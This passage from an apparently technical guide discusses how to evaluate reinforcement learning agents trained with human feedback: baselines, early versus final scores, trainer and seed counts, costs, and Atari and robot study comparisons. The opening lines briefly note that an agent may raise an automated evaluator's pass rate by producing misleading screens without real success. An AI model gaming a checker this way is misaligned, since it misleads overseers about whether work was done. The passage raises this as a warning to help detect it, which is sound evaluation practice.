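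It is a warning sign when the pass rate rises but the success rate in a sample checked by people does not. It helps to estimate the evaluator's error rates separately for each kind of task and to measure them again on the current agent's attempts. If the evaluator can't tell a misleading screen from a real success, it needs more information than the final screenshot.

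## Measuring whether the feedback helped

Correcting errors in a person's feedback makes it more accurate, but giving accurate feedback can still be a poor use of the person's time. To find out whether the feedback helped, a designer has to compare the agent with others that learned without it.

### Four agents to compare

A fair test trains four agents with the same network and the same number of environment steps:

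- one on environment reward alone;
- one on human feedback alone;
- one on both;
- one on environment reward and a different human signal that takes the same amount of a person's time, such as demonstrations instead of scores.

Feedback helped if the agent trained on both signals outperforms the one trained on environment reward alone. If the agent trained on both only matches the one trained on feedback alone, the environment reward added nothing, as may be true of FRESH in Bowling. The fourth agent shows whether the person could have taught more in another way.

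Published tests often leave out at least one of these agents. Poole and Lee note that neither version of COACH was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and that Christiano and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of learning from people.

All four agents should be judged only on environment reward. If a graph included human reward, an agent that repeated the same actions to collect praise would appear successful. If feedback influences the choice of action, a second test with the feedback weight set to zero shows what the Q-network itself has learned.

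Each agent also needs the same amount of tuning. A designer who tries four weights for the feedback and collects new feedback each time uses four times as much human time as the final run alone.

### Early, total and final scores

Suppose feedback gives an agent a score of 50 from the first episode, but the agent never improves. Another agent learns from environment reward alone, and its score rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 800 episodes and then stays there.

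| Episodes | Score with feedback | Score without | Total with feedback | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 25 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 600 | 50 | 75 | 30,000 | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 50,000 | 60,000 |

After 600 episodes, the agent with feedback has a higher total score but a lower current score. After 1,000, it is behind on both. The same reversal occurs in real results, where DQfD led early in almost every Atari game, but a DQN without demonstrations reached a higher best score in about half of them.

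Early performance matters most when mistakes are expensive, as they are on a robot. The total score over training matters when the agent does useful work while it learns, and the final score matters when all the training takes place in a simulator.

Another measure is how long an agent takes to reach a fixed score. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) counts the frames an agent needs to pass the average human score in each game. The choice of target can decide which agent looks faster. In the example, the agent with feedback reaches 40 points immediately and the agent without feedback takes 320 episodes, but only the agent without feedback ever reaches 60.

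Even "final score" has several meanings. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest average score its agent reached at any point in training. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) averages each run over its last 10%. If an agent's score swings between 0 and 100, the first method gives 100 and the second gives 50.

### Steps, minutes, trainers and seeds

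A result is hard to interpret without the number of environment steps, minutes of human time, trainers and seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so each new seed gives the agent different initial weights and random moves.

The term "step" needs a definition because Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the length of its Atari runs as 2.5 million steps, or 10 million frames. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the amount of experience by a factor of four.

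Human minutes should include instructions, practice, breaks and time spent watching without responding. A count of labels leaves this time out.

More seeds can't make up for too few trainers. If scores vary with standard deviation σ_p between trainers and σ_s between seeds, the average over n trainers with k seeds each has a standard error of

√( σ_p²/n + σ_s²/(nk) )

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between trainers and 20 points between runs with the same trainer. If the aim is to predict results for other trainers, thirty runs with one trainer's feedback give a standard error of 20.3 points. Dividing the same thirty runs among ten trainers reduces it to 7.3.

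Lintunen and Machado train agents without human feedback. They use five runs per game and calculate 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs. A study with human feedback should instead resample the trainers, keeping each trainer's runs together, because runs that use the same person's feedback share that person's mistakes.

### When saving steps costs more

The following numbers are invented. An agent needs 50 million steps to learn a task from environment reward, or 10 million steps and ten hours of a person's feedback. One machine simulates 1,000 steps a second and costs $2 an hour. The person costs $30 an hour.

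| | No feedback, one machine | No feedback, ten machines | Feedback, one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 50 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| Machine hours | 13.9 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| Human hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | $28 | $28 | $306 |
| Time until finished | 13.9 hours | 1.4 hours | At least 10 hours |

Training with feedback takes 80% fewer environment steps but costs eleven times as much. Running ten simulators in parallel is cheaper and faster than using feedback, provided the agent learns equally well from parallel experience. A paper that reported only environment steps would make feedback look clearly better.

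Spending $300 on the person saves money only if the 40 million steps avoided would have cost more than $7.50 per million, and here they cost $0.56 per million. A robot that takes ten actions a second would need 46 days for those steps, so feedback would easily be worth $300 there. The savings would also cover the $300 if one set of recorded labels could be reused to train 14 agents.

### Approval compared with demonstrations

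In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (2022), Verma and Acar tested two kinds of human signal in the same game. Two DQN agents each control a cannon and shoot at descending spaceships, which are too tough for one cannon to destroy easily. The reward for each agent is

20 × (its share of the hits) × (1 − the difference between the two shares)

If both agents land half the hits, each earns 10. If one lands three quarters, the rewards are 7.5 and 2.5, so the pair earns half as much in total.

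In one experiment, a person held down a key when the agents seemed to be cooperating, which added +1 to the game's reward. The person did this for up to 60 of the 150 training games. To help the person keep up, Verma and Acar slowed the game and paused it for 1.5 seconds after each kill. Feedback in the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. The agents improved with 30 or more games of feedback, and with 60 they earned almost twice the average reward of agents without feedback.

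In the other experiment, two people played the game together and recorded 200,000 transitions. Agents that drew half of each batch from these recordings did somewhat better than agents without them. Agents trained only on the recordings failed to learn to cooperate.

Verma and Acar's comparison is weak evidence that approval teaches more than demonstrations. They do not report how long each kind of teaching took. They also added the demonstrations to the replay buffer without a margin loss, an approach that had worked poorly in early tests by Hester and colleagues. All the approval came from one person. The agents with 10 to 60 games of feedback were branches of the same training run, so a lucky start could have raised several of the results together.

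### Equal numbers of labels

Metz and colleagues compared six feedback types using five seeds and 10,000 labels per type, but the same number of labels can take different amounts of a person's time depending on the type. A person would need 8 to 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. Giving 10,000 demonstrations would require an expert to control the agent for up to 500,000 steps.

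Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which calls into question the common practice of relying on comparisons. Ratings and comparisons were also more sensitive to errors. As Metz and colleagues added noise, the rewards learned from them drifted further from the true reward than those learned from judgements of groups of similar states.

A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent. In a simulated walking task with a four-legged body, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agents performed poorly. With a humanoid body, less accurate rewards produced agents nearly as good as the expert. To test whether feedback helped, researchers therefore have to train an agent and measure its behaviour, because the accuracy of the feedback model can be misleading.

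Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types worked as well as the best single type in one running task, but no better than a typical single type in a walking task. The experiments used PPO, so the ranking may differ for a DQN.

### The main studies side by side

The table lists the main experiments with Q-learners, along with closely related ones that used other learners.

| Study | Signal | Where it enters | Trainers | Tasks | Compared with | Result |
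|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone (2010, 2012) | Scores | Eight places | Real, very few | 2 | SARSA(λ); feedback alone | Guiding the choice of action worked best |
| Griffith and colleagues | Right or wrong | Choice of action | Simulated | 2 | Learner alone; three other methods | Best with perfect labels, mixed otherwise |
| Hester and colleagues (DQfD) | Demonstrations | Buffer and loss | 1 real | 42 | DQN; imitation | Early lead in 41 games, often lost later |
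| Warnell and colleagues (Deep TAMER) | Scores | Replaces reward | 9 real | 1 | Double DQN; TAMER | Beat both, and most trainers |
| Arakawa and colleagues (DQN-TAMER) | Scores | Choice of action | Simulated | 2 | DQN; Deep TAMER; summed reward | Best after the trainer left |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Comparisons, demonstrations | Reward and loss | Mostly simulated | 9 | Imitation; game reward | Beat imitation in most games |
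| Xiao and colleagues (FRESH) | Labels on actions and states | Added to reward | Real, 5 sets of labels per game | 2 | Published double DQN scores; human expert | Matched or beat the expert |
| Guan and colleagues (EXPAND) | Labels and marks | Loss | Mostly simulated, 3 real | 5 | Labels alone; DQN-TAMER | 35% fewer steps in two games |
| Wei and colleagues | Right or wrong | Choice of action | Simulated | 1 | DQN; DQN-TAMER | Usually better, unless 40% of labels were wrong |
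| Verma and Acar | Approval or demonstrations | Reward or buffer | 1 or 2 real | 1 | DQN | Approval almost doubled reward |
| *Pref-GUIDE* | Scores turned into comparisons | Replaces reward | 50 real | 3 | *GUIDE* | Voting did best in all three |

Seven of the eleven studies used only one or two tasks, and five relied mainly or entirely on simulated trainers. Only *Pref-GUIDE* had more than ten people train agents with its main method.

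Simulated trainers usually base their feedback on information that a person would have to work out, such as the game's score, the distance to the goal or the choices of an agent that has already learned the task. Tests with simulated trainers show whether an algorithm can use good advice, but not whether people can provide it. They can underestimate or overestimate how well human feedback would work. People's labels worked better than simulated ones in Pac-Man, but worse in three of the games that Ibarz and colleagues tested.

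Poole and Lee consider DQN-TAMER's overall benefit unclear because Arakawa and colleagues tested it on a few simple tasks with simulated feedback. The simulated trainer judged every move by the same rule, which a real person rarely does. The experiments therefore support the claim that DQN-TAMER tolerates delayed and missing scores, but they don't show how well it would work with a person whose standards shift.

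None of the studies compared two kinds of signal using equal amounts of human time. Guan and colleagues came closest by giving students the same time limit with and without marks on the screen.

Comparing scores from different papers is also risky, because small changes to a game can affect them. Kapturowski and colleagues trained their agent both on the standard Atari games and with "sticky actions", a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. With sticky actions, the agent's average score fell from 262 to 213 in Bowling and from 46,735 to 7,821 in Pitfall. Scores varied so much between runs that chance may explain part of the difference, which is another reason not to compare single scores from separate papers.

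### Do the original games still need people?

Bowling, Skiing, Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge became popular tests of human help because ordinary DQNs played them badly. Later agents have passed the average human score in all four without human feedback or demonstrations. The table uses scores from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues and from Kapturowski and colleagues, whose agent is called MEME. In Skiing, a score closer to zero is better.

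| Player | Frames per game | Bowling | Skiing | Pitfall | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | 23 | −17,098 | −229 | 0 |
| Average human | – | 161 | −4,337 | 6,464 | 4,753 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 34 | −25,261 | 274 | 200 |
| Agent57 | More than 78 billion | 251 | −4,203 | 18,756 | 9,352 |
| MEME | 200 million | 262 | −3,402 | 574 | 2,863 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 262 | −3,273 | 46,735 | 12,437 |

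Both agents build on the DQN. They add a curiosity bonus and learn 32 policies that differ in the weight of this bonus and in their discount factor. A controller learns which policies to use in each game.

The discount factor matters most in Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004, so the agent can hardly connect it with the missed gate. With γ = 0.9999, the weight is 0.90. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that this higher value made training unstable in many other games, so Agent57 selects it only where it helps.

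Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score in Skiing, which is 41 years of play at the normal speed of 60 frames a second. MEME passed the human score in all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play. By comparison, a Deep TAMER session lasted fifteen minutes and brought Bowling scores to about 180.

Agents with less experience still do badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a DQN averaged 34 points in Bowling and PPO averaged 67. After 10 million frames, none of the five agents in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* averaged above zero in Pitfall, and the four with Skiing results did worse than the paper's random player.

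More recent methods have not closed this gap. Lintunen and Machado built an agent that discovers reusable skills, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder, without human guidance. They compared it with three strong agents over 200 million frames. None achieved a positive average score in Pitfall, and none beat the human score in Skiing or Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent learned skills for crossing some of Pitfall's obstacles but could not use them to score points.

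Search offers another way to explore without people. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs many copies of a game and regularly restarts failed copies from a saved state of the most successful one. When copies tie on score, the program chooses the one in the least familiar state. A second program then learns to play from the best paths, starting near the end of each path and gradually moving back. The search needed about a tenth as much experience as standard curiosity methods. The resulting policies set new records in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall among methods without game-specific knowledge.

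Mhammedi and Cohan also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from camera images without demonstrations. Experiments that use human help in such simulations should therefore include a search or curiosity baseline, because beating a plain DQN shows only that people can compensate for weak exploration.

These alternatives are much less practical for physical robots. A robot can't return instantly to a saved state, and at ten actions a second it would need 113 days to take as many actions as MEME took in 390 million frames. HIL-SERL learned most of its real-robot tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours, with a person ready to take over. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the limits on robot time show why human help can still be worthwhile on a robot even though it no longer is in an Atari simulator.
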